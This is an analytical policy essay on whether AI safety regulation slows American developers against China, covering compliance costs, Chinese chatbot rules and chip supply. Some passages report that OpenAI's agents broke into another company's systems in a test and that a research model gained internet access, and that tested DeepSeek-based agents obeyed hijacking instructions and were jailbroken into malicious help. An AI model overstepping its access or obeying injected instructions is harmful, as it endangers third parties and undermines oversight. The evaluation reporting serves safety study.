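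Attempts to override state laws have added to the uncertainty. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply in the meantime. In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both houses in November, one of the sponsors began rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. A developer planning for 2027 therefore can't know whether federal law will replace the state rules or add to them.

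A single national law would reduce this uncertainty even if it were stricter than most state laws. Companies that complain about the patchwork of state laws therefore have good reason to want a single law, though not necessarily a weak one.

### What a 2 per cent cost means in days

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the cost of complying with SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. All three would require the largest developers to publish their safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report dangerous results and not retaliate against whistleblowers.

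Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that already run such tests, spend $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work, which is at most 0.1 per cent of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected OpenAI's next flagship model to cost to train. People who worked at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would raise the real figure to about 1 per cent. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for the rules he expected campaigners to seek next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

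He put America's advantage in computing power at about ten to one. A 2 per cent cost would reduce that to 9.8 to one.

This can be turned into time. Suppose the computing power used to train frontier models grows by a factor g each year, and a rule raises the cost of training by a fraction c. The developer then reaches any given scale later by

delay in years = ln(1 + c) / ln(g)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a 2 per cent increase in the cost of training delays a developer by about four and a half days, and a 10 per cent increase by about three weeks. Alexander conceded that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might be ten such increases. Ten compounding increases of 10 per cent would multiply the cost of training by 2.6 and delay a developer by about seven months, which is the whole American lead.

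The formula counts only financial costs. It leaves out the time a finished model waits for approval, the projects that managers shelve because they are unsure of the law, and the firms that are never started. It also assumes that a developer facing higher costs waits for its budget to grow. In practice the developer might raise more money instead, so this assumption overstates the delay.

It also treats the delay as constant, although a rule that slows research itself lengthens the delay every year. A 2 per cent slowdown loses about a week a year. A 10 per cent slowdown would use up a seven-month lead in roughly six years if Chinese developers kept their pace.

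In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* (2025), the essayist Rohit Krishnan argued that rules slow AI development because a company can't keep safety compliance separate from everything else it does. Facebook's legal department employs about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 staff, or 2.5 per cent, but in his view it slows the business by much more than that, because other employees have to wait for its approval and work around its objections. He granted that the lawyers presumably prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He also suspected that compliance work would deter some of the talented young researchers AI companies want to hire.

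Krishnan's other objection is that rules accumulate. He wrote that regulation of finance after the 2008 crash, of aviation after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and of drugs all began with sensible precautions and then grew. An estimate based on today's bills may therefore be far too low, because it can't include the cost of rules that haven't been written yet. Alexander used aviation after 2001 to argue the opposite. He thought a small AI disaster could cause a similar overreaction, so cheap rules that made such a disaster less likely could save the industry from expensive ones later.

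Recent events give some support to both Alexander and Krishnan. Alexander thought one law, Colorado's AI Act of 2024, really could slow America. It would have made schools, hospitals and businesses assess their AI systems every year for discrimination. In May 2026, before it took effect, Colorado replaced it with a milder law based on notices. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original. Colorado's change and Europe's postponements show that legislators sometimes retreat when costs become apparent. But the FRONTIER Act's list of duties has grown since the summer's AI incidents, which looks more like what Krishnan predicted.

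OpenAI has since reported, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that monitoring its most capable models takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power those models use, a much higher figure than Alexander's 2 per cent. If all of a developer's computing cost 20 per cent more, the formula would give a delay of about six weeks. The true delay is smaller because OpenAI monitors only some of its work. The laws in the table don't require this kind of monitoring, but if legislators made it compulsory, compliance would cost a good deal more than Alexander allowed for.

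Alexander's estimate is persuasive for the disclosure and testing laws he examined, and even Krishnan wrote that most current proposals did not yet seem likely to make America fall behind through over-regulation. Krishnan's argument is stronger for a future system of licences and approvals, though he did not estimate how much such a system would slow developers.

Both also compared safety rules with chip exports. Alexander cited projections that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the American advantage in computing power to about 2:1. By the formula above, a fall from 10:1 to 2:1 would lose the United States a full year, about 80 times as much as his 2 per cent would. Krishnan agreed that restrictions on chip exports are probably good.

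### What earlier rules did to start-ups

The strongest evidence that a technology law can stop firms from starting comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Rebecca Janßen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019 and found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They argued that some of the missing apps would have become popular, because nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. They estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they would otherwise have got from apps.

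The study compares the store before and after the law, so other changes in those years could account for part of the fall. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in EU technology companies with those in the United States, before and after May 2018. Weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18 per cent relative to American ones, and the average amount per deal fell by about 40 per cent. These figures cover the first few months, when investors had most reason to wait and see.

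Neither result transfers easily to frontier models. A small app maker can go under because it can't afford a privacy lawyer, but any company able to train a frontier model can afford one. The GDPR also applied to firms of every size, while SB 53 exempts most firms. The studies are a better guide to the companies that build products on top of frontier models, and to rules that cover every user of AI, such as Colorado's original act. Such rules could slow the adoption of AI across the economy with little effect on frontier development.

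### Late arrivals in Europe

European law has delayed AI products too. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't offer it in the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator had asked for more information. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones for about five months, a delay it blamed on the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. Meta's assistant reached Europe in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch.

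Companies choose how to explain such delays. Apple was fighting the Commission over the competition rules it blamed, so it had a motive to make them look harmful. Even so, Europeans did get useful products months late.

But companies can keep developing a model while its sale in Europe is delayed. Google, Apple and Meta continued their research in the United States during those months, and they could still sell everywhere else. European rules also apply to Chinese companies that sell in Europe. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app because it was dissatisfied with the company's answers about how it handled personal data. Delays like these could put Europe behind in using AI, but they do very little to give China a lead over American developers.

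Europe has few frontier developers of its own. The signatories of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models include the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the French company Mistral, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused to sign.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford thinks regulation, which many people blame for Europe's weakness in technology, matters far less than other causes. As Abiri summarises her argument, European start-ups struggle with shallow and fragmented capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, restrictive immigration policies and inflexible labour markets. She accepts that digital rules impose real costs, particularly on small firms. Europe trailed America in software long before the GDPR, which fits her account. If she is right, copying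 European rules would not by itself give America European results, because America would keep its investors, its bankruptcy law and its appeal to foreign researchers. But the costs of the rules could still be significant, even if other causes matter more.

### Rules that help

Some rules make an industry more inventive. In the 1990s Michael Porter, a Harvard business professor, and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental regulation can prompt innovations that partly or even more than fully offset the cost of compliance. This is known as the Porter hypothesis.

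There is good evidence for the modest claim that environmental rules can encourage cleaner technology. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research in 2017 and reached that conclusion, adding that the rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. There is less evidence for the bolder claim that rules make regulated firms more competitive overall. Abiri writes that a meta-analysis by Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb "confirms that environmental regulations consistently drive innovation", but his footnote describes a finding about productivity instead. Cohen and Tubb were also more cautious than Abiri, reporting that most of the estimates they pooled were statistically indistinguishable from zero and that positive effects were more likely for whole countries than for single firms.

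By analogy, AI safety rules should encourage better monitoring, testing and security. These would help American developers compete with Chinese ones if they also made models more useful or harder to steal. Alexander expects models to become harder to steal, because SB 53 makes large developers describe how they protect unreleased models from theft. Krishnan replied that laboratories already guard models worth billions, and that theft did not seem to be driving Chinese progress.

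Abiri's other evidence comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which start-ups test products under supervision. It cut the average time to authorisation by 40 per cent, and firms that successfully completed their tests raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. Successful firms would probably have attracted more money anyway, so a more careful study's estimate of a 15 per cent increase in funding is more believable. The sandbox also speeds up a licence that financial firms already need, whereas American frontier developers need no licence to train or release a model. Abiri also cites a survey in which investors said they wanted clear regulation, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies.

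He acknowledges that rules can also be very expensive. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking law after the 2008 crash, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks disproportionately.

Abiri's most instructive example is drug approval, which he takes as proof that well-run regulation can be quick. The median time that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months in the most recent period he cites, after Congress set deadlines for decisions and introduced fees to pay for more reviewers. But 9.9 months is still longer than America's average lead over China in frontier AI.

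National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was considering requiring government clearance before companies release certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared it to an FDA review. If every American model had to wait ten months for clearance and Chinese models did not, the best model on public sale would usually be Chinese. American companies would lose sales and users before they lost the technical lead. A review lasting two or three weeks would have neither effect.

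### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its own training twice in 2026, which gives an idea of how much time an interruption can take. In July, its AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and training resumed on 1 October.

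Together the two pauses lasted 25 days, about an eighth of a seven-month lead. Counting all 25 days as lost would exaggerate the delay, because much of OpenAI's work continued. The company said in *Pacing our model development* that it had not paused all research, training or products. But the delay could also have been longer than 25 days. OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August many tasks were still waiting to move to safer systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported experts' estimates that the computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

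The pauses also had some benefits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while testing its defences in September. This is the sort of innovation that the modest version of the Porter hypothesis predicts. The discovery made software safer but didn't speed up the arrival of OpenAI's next model.

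The United States kept its lead during these months and may even have extended it, but this is weak evidence of how much pauses slow development, because other American developers kept working.

A voluntary pause is also a poor test of what a law would do. OpenAI chose when to stop, which work to exempt and what would count as safe enough to resume, and it could have ended the pause early if a competitor had pulled ahead. Fear of competitors affects these decisions. Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A law could make all American developers stop under the same conditions, so none would lose ground to another, though Chinese developers could still gain on all of them.

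A law could also lengthen a pause. OpenAI's engineers could restart training as soon as they were satisfied with their own repairs, but under a law they might have to convince an official first. The wait would then depend on how many qualified reviewers the government employed and whether they had a deadline.

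## How China regulates AI, and whether it regulates better

Chinese developers gain from Western rules only if China's own rules burden them less, and experts disagree about how heavy China's rules are. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, Sheehan (2026), who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, counted more than half a dozen binding national regulations and called them the most extensive and burdensome in the world. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri quotes, calls the same system lenient. Sheehan looks mainly at what companies must do before they launch a product, while Zhang focuses on how seldom the authorities stop one.

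### From a finished model to a public chatbot

The main rules for a Chinese company that wants to offer its own model as a chatbot are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which AGORA, a database of AI laws, publishes in English. Seven government bodies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

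Under these rules, the company did not need permission to train its model or to use it internally for as long as it liked. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI but don't offer it to the public in mainland China. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) says the exemption also covers AI services for businesses.

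When the company wants to open the chatbot to the public, it must comply with Article 17, which covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes ordinary chatbots. The company must first file a description of its algorithm with the CAC, including its purpose and an assessment of its risks. It must also carry out a security assessment.

A national standard in force since November 2025 explains how to do the assessment. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators use it when they review filings. It lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright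 infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

The company writes its own test questions and must update them at least once a month. The standard sets minimum numbers and pass marks:

| Test | Questions to prepare | Questions to sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
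| Does the model produce harmful content? | 2,000 | 1,000 for human checkers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Does it refuse what it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer what it should answer? | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

A company can't pass the third test by making its chatbot refuse every question about China, because the test must include questions about the country's political system, history, beliefs and ethnic groups. The assessment also covers more than politics. The first test must include at least 400 questions from the "socialist core values" group and at least 450 on discrimination.

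The company also has to check its training data. It may not use a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from that source is illegal or "unhealthy". Human checkers then examine at least 4,000 items from the filtered data, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable.

It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which passes them on to Beijing. Article 17 mentions assessments and filings but not a licence. In 2023, however, companies needed the regulator's approval before launching, and Zhang describes this as the world's first licensing requirement for such services. Eleven companies received approval on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Others waited several months, and Sheehan reports that some gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

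Approval has since become easier. Lawyers told Zhang that from late 2023 many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office. More than 40 models and applications had approval by January 2024, and the CAC counted 302 by the end of that year.

### After the launch

Labelling rules in force since September 2025 require the company to put two marks on what its chatbot produces. People can see or hear the first, such as a caption on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. The second is in the file's metadata and identifies the service that made it. Social media platforms must look for these marks and warn users about synthetic content. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then keep a record for at least six months.

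The company must also monitor what users type. The standard calls for it to keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, update it weekly and suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content. If the chatbot itself produces illegal content, Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires the company to stop it, retrain the model and report the incident.

For penalties, the Interim Measures refer to other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law. Amendments to that law took effect in January 2026 and raised the maximum fine for the gravest breaches to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million. That is trivial for a company such as Alibaba. Suspension of its service, which Article 21 of the Interim Measures allows in serious cases, would hurt it far more. The amendments also added an article on AI, which promises ethics rules, risk monitoring, and support for research and computing infrastructure,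 but doesn't require any safety test.

In February 2024 a court in Guangzhou cited the Interim Measures when it ordered an AI company to pay 10,000 yuan for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Zhang's statement in 2024 that nobody had yet used these laws to hold a Chinese AI company accountable for an infringement was therefore already slightly out of date. Enforcement has grown since. In the first phase of a campaign in 2025, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products. *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, in the lawyers' guide Legal 500, says the authorities have moved from writing rules to active supervision.

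A newer set of rules applies to chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The CAC and four other agencies published them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The University of Cologne says they were the first national rules anywhere devoted to human-like AI, and that they treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. They cover only services that provide sustained emotional interaction, not every chatbot with a friendly tone.

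Companies that offer human-like AI services must give users an easy way to leave a conversation, sign agreements with them, and collect details such as their age and guardian, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. The rules worried the industry, and ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translated a Chinese article whose title described big technology firms as sleepless. As the deadline approached in July, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable their custom human-like agents.

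### Speed and predictability

China writes AI rules quickly. The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and finished them three months later. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Chinese officials call their method "small, fast, flexible". They write a narrow rule for one problem, reuse parts of earlier rules, and leave the details to technical standards that companies help draft. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax worked on the national standard described above.

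Zhang Linghan (2026) defended this method in *Progressive AI regulation*, published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. She argued that regulators had intervened when a technology began to cause concrete social problems and had not tried to regulate AI in the abstract. She is listed among the standard's main drafters, so she is not neutral, but Sheehan largely agrees with her. He adds that regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, and have since learned a lot from designing tests and reading the results. He thinks enforcement has become more reasonable as a result.

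For companies, the system is less predictable than the standard's exact pass marks suggest. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in July 2024 that the company's model had failed its first review for unclear reasons. The company guessed what to change and passed the second time, but the process took months.

The technology crackdown of 2020 to 2022 is the strongest evidence that China's regulators are not reliably friendly to business. In November 2020 they stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. That July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company sold shares in New York. Zhang writes that the campaign moved far faster than anything American or European regulators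 had done, and that it frightened investors and deterred people from starting consumer technology companies.

She sees this as part of a cycle in which regulators first give companies room to grow, then suddenly become strict, then relax again, according to The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech*. The Strategist's interview with her, *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, quotes her description of the system as one of "hierarchy, volatility, and fragility". An AI company that benefits from today's leniency therefore can't count on it lasting the ten years a large investment may take to pay off.

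### The case that leniency helps, and its price

Zhang argues that the Chinese government is lenient because it has too much at stake in AI to restrain it severely. It invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. When she was writing, the economy was weak and American export controls had made catching up more urgent. The AI rules also signaled to local officials, investors and courts that Beijing wanted the industry to grow, so a law that appeared to restrict the industry could benefit it.

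In November 2023, for example, the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a picture made with an AI image generator could be copyrighted because the user had put creative effort into choosing the prompts and settings. American authorities had generally refused such protection. The presiding judge said afterwards that recognising copyright would encourage people to use AI in creative work.

Zhang compared this friendly treatment with European legislation and American lawsuits. A later settlement supports her point about lawsuits. In 2025 the American developer Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books it had used for training. The settlement adds to the copyright handicap Lehane complained of, and repealing AI safety rules would not remove that handicap.

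Zhang gave several reasons why the short-term advantage she expected from this leniency might not last. Chinese companies that expand abroad have to obey foreign rules. The copyright decision could flood the market with AI-generated material, discourage human creators and reduce the supply of good training data. In an earlier article, Zhang (2023) warned that failing to protect citizens could harm productivity and growth, and that shielding large companies from accountability could entrench them and eventually stifle innovation.

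Zhang worried most about accidents. Officials under orders to promote AI may ignore signs of danger. The central government can act forcefully once a problem becomes obvious, but by then the damage may be hard or expensive to reverse. She saw this pattern in China's handling of Covid-19, the energy shortages of 2021 and the property market. If she is right, the leniency that now helps Chinese developers also makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster would probably bring another crackdown.

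The new rules of 2025 and 2026 make it harder to call China's regulation lenient across the board, but they fit Zhang's theory of cycles. She has never argued that China's system is better. In *Let a Thousand AI Regimes Bloom* (Zhang, 2025), she preferred the American system, in which states can experiment and courts can review what regulators do.

### Protection of citizens and correction of mistakes

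Chinese users have some useful protections against AI companies. They can opt out of having their conversations used for training, and under the standard this should take no more than four clicks from the main screen. Companies must accept complaints, protect personal information and prevent discrimination. Many Americans have no legal right to most of these protections because the United States has no general federal privacy law.

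People in China have much less protection from the state than from companies. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes information control as a core design requirement of China's system. The same tests screen for racist answers and political dissent, and companies must report illegal content to the authorities. The protections from companies may also be weaker in practice than on paper. Zhang wrote in 2024 that the laws offered "little protective value to the Chinese public", and CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the standard when companies compete fiercely and replace their models often.

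China has corrected some mistakes in its AI rules faster than most Western legislatures could have. The draft rules of April 2023 would have made companies guarantee that their training data were true and accurate, which no developer could do. After companies and scholars objected, the final version required "effective measures" to improve accuracy and added the exemption for research. Officials also relaxed the approval process within months.

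This works best when a mistake harms companies with access to officials. Chinese citizens can't vote the government out, newspapers can't freely investigate a faulty AI system that the police use, and courts rarely overrule central government policy. The United States is slower to change a bad law, but a company, a newspaper or an affected citizen can challenge it in public, which makes it harder for officials to hide a serious failure.

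### Could censorship make better AI?

In early 2023, the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a surprising argument for China's system in *How China might crush the West in the race to AGI*. He thought the great weaknesses of large language models were that they made things up and that developers could not make them follow any set of values consistently. No Western law required companies to solve these problems, but China would ban a chatbot that departed from the party line. Marcus argued that Chinese developers would therefore have to solve a version of the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

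Marcus expected Chinese developers to begin with cheap manual labour and then invest in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit facts and rules. He thought this could let China overtake the West. He disliked censorship, but wanted Western governments to create a similar incentive through strict rules on truthfulness, including strong penalties when a chatbot defames people.

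Like supporters of the Porter hypothesis, he pointed to environmental standards, which had spurred electric cars. He also suggested that a 1966 restriction on the US Army's use of fixed-wing aircraft had encouraged better helicopters. Abiri makes a similar claim about Tesla and the Chinese car maker BYD. But BYD also received large subsidies, so we can't tell from its success how much the rules achieved by themselves.

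Contrary to what Marcus expected, the leading Chinese developers build large language models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, as their American competitors do. Censorship also turned out not to require solving alignment. A company can block forbidden words, check answers with a second program before the user sees them, and train the model on approved answers to sensitive questions, all of which the national standard recommends. These methods can keep a chatbot away from known sensitive topics without making it truthful or obedient in general.

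CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse than American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (wording meant to get round a model's safeguards), compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

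Marcus's theory predicts the opposite, because a company that had learned to control its model's values should have been able to make it refuse such requests. The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek, which adds further filters in its own app. But anyone can run the published weights without those filters, so the result matters for open-weight models. The result is from 2025, so it is weak evidence about newer Chinese models.

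Censorship affects Chinese models' answers. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. In a later test with a larger set of questions, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when testers asked in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. It showed almost no censorship in Spanish and Arabic. A Chinese user and a foreign user can therefore get quite different accounts of the same event from the same model.

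There is little sign that censorship makes models worse at other work. Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model at the time, though it was as heavily censored in Chinese as any model CAISI had tested. Censorship probably hurts companies mainly by taking up staff and time for tests and by making foreign customers suspicious. Even so, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models.

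### Severe risks

Most of the Western proposals in this dispute concern catastrophic risks, but Chinese officials designed their approval process for other dangers. The standard lists 31 risks, and neither loss of control over AI nor help with weapons of mass destruction is among them. Some broad categories, such as endangering national security, might cover instructions for making such weapons, but the standard doesn't require companies to test whether their models could provide them.

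The pass mark would also be far too low, because a model that gives 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions still passes. Society can tolerate a chatbot that is offensive in one answer out of ten, but not one that gives working instructions for a biological weapon that often. The exemption for research and internal use would let a company run a dangerous model in its own laboratory without any assessment under these rules.

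China has addressed severe risks mainly in voluntary guidance. In September 2025 a standards committee under the CAC's direction published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses loss of control and the danger that AI will spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework does not require developers to pass a test for these dangers before releasing a model.

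A more detailed proposal came from the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Their framework of July 2025 sets yellow lines, which are early warnings, and red lines, which no model should cross. It covers biological threats, cyber attacks, manipulation, deception, self-replication and AI that carries out its own research without control. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and Western models and found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Today's models are much stronger, so these tests do not show that they are still below the red lines.

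This is similar to what leading American developers do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a list of dangerous abilities to test for and the protections they promise to add if a model has them. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. In China, the best-known document of this kind came from a research laboratory, while the companies that make the most popular models published much less.

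Chinese AI companies did publish some safety information. Seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments in December 2024 to test their models for dangerous behaviour. When DeepSeek described R1 in the journal Nature in September 2025, it included safety tests. It rated the model's safety without external filters as moderate, about the same as an American model from 2024, and higher with the filters on. This was an improvement on a year and a half earlier, when, according to Zhang, some leading Chinese models had not been rigorously tested for dangerous abilities.

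In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants tighter control of AI, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba received a D or D−, as did the American companies Meta and xAI. The index relied heavily on published information, so a company that tests its models in secret would score badly, though secret tests don't help outsiders judge whether a model is safe.

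American practice is also unreliable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report, and xAI released Grok 4 that July without one. In June 2026 President Trump created a programme for the government to test powerful new models 30 days before release, but Sheehan notes that it is voluntary. Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version with a 90-day period because he feared it would endanger America's lead over China.

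Neither the Chinese government nor the US federal government makes developers prove that a new model can't help cause a catastrophe. China's chatbot rules also have no counterpart to what California's SB 53 does about catastrophic risks. But Chinese regulators, unlike American ones, have a working system for reviewing models before the public can use them. They could add questions about weapons or deception to that review fairly quickly if Beijing decided to.

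Zhao notes in *China's new AI rules* that the earlier regulations gave little guidance on ethics or autonomous agents, and that new measures in 2026 aimed to fill these gaps. Rules issued in March require organisations to set up ethics committees if their AI work poses ethical risks, and to seek expert review for some activities that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. A committee inside the company might notice a dangerous project, but it might also approve whatever the company wants, as Zhang suspected earlier ethics reviews did.

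### Less regulation or better regulation

China regulates public chatbots more than the United States does. A Chinese company has to pass several government tests before launching one, while an American company doesn't have to pass any. The claim that China regulates less is closer to the truth for research, because the Interim Measures leave developers free to train models and use them internally. But American developers have the same freedom, so it gives China no advantage at the frontier. Chinese developers do avoid some copyright lawsuits and the duty to publish plans for catastrophic risks, though avoiding that duty can't be worth much if Scott Alexander's low estimate of compliance costs is right.

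The claim that China regulates better has more support if it refers to China's method. Narrow rules, quick revision and regulators who test models themselves seem to have kept costs down. Sheehan's strongest evidence is the timing. When the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, China's best models were far behind and the gap looked likely to grow, but within 18 months DeepSeek had shaken Silicon Valley. His claim that China "largely caught up" is generous given an average lag of seven months, but the rules clearly didn't prevent rapid progress.

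They probably didn't cause it either. Sheehan himself gives most of the credit to talented researchers, capital and computing power. Chinese models improved after the authorities relaxed the approval process in late 2023, which a defender of light regulation could cite in support. Looser rules don't explain DeepSeek's progress very well, though, because it was mainly a research company before its chatbot became famous in January 2025, and the rules for public chatbots had little effect on its research.

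The evidence therefore supports only a weak form of premise 2. Chinese rules and current American ones both do little to slow frontier research, and nobody has shown that China's rules speed it up. American legislators could copy how China revises its rules and trains its regulators without copying its censorship. They would have to design tests for catastrophic risks themselves, because China has not yet made such tests compulsory.

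## Chips, electricity and automated research as sources of a lasting lead

If current rules in both countries do little to slow frontier research, a lasting lead has to come from something a rival can't quickly copy. Ideas spread between AI companies within months, but advanced chips are much harder to copy because only a few companies have the machines, materials and experience to make them. Electricity, researchers and money also matter, and AI systems that do AI research might one day turn a small lead into a large one.

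### How the world's computing power is divided

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production figures that the United States has 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 and China has about 10 per cent, including the chips it makes itself. China received about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but they were weaker on average. The American share of computing power is rising. It was 60 to 63 per cent between 2022 and 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's yearly figures as relayed by Banyan Hill, an investment publisher.

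These shares count chips by location, so they leave out the ones that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* included them and estimated China's computing power at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, a common unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. One author counted chips from every source, while another independently worked backwards from what Chinese models need for training and daily use. Their answers were nearly the same, though they trust the estimate only to within a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May, which would give China about 14 per cent.

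### Why China can't yet make enough chips

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would add less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

The tightest limit is currently high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, which limits the tasks they do well.

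Huawei also depends on SMIC, the Chinese factory company that makes its processors. Chipmakers print many processors on each silicon wafer, and a single flaw can ruin one. If flaws fall at random, the share of processors that work (the yield) is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of flaws per square centimetre and A is the processor's area. A large processor is more likely to contain a flaw, so yields fall quickly as size goes up. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated SMIC's yield on its 7-nanometre process at 26 per cent in September 2026, compared with 90 per cent at the Taiwanese company TSMC, as Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, reports.

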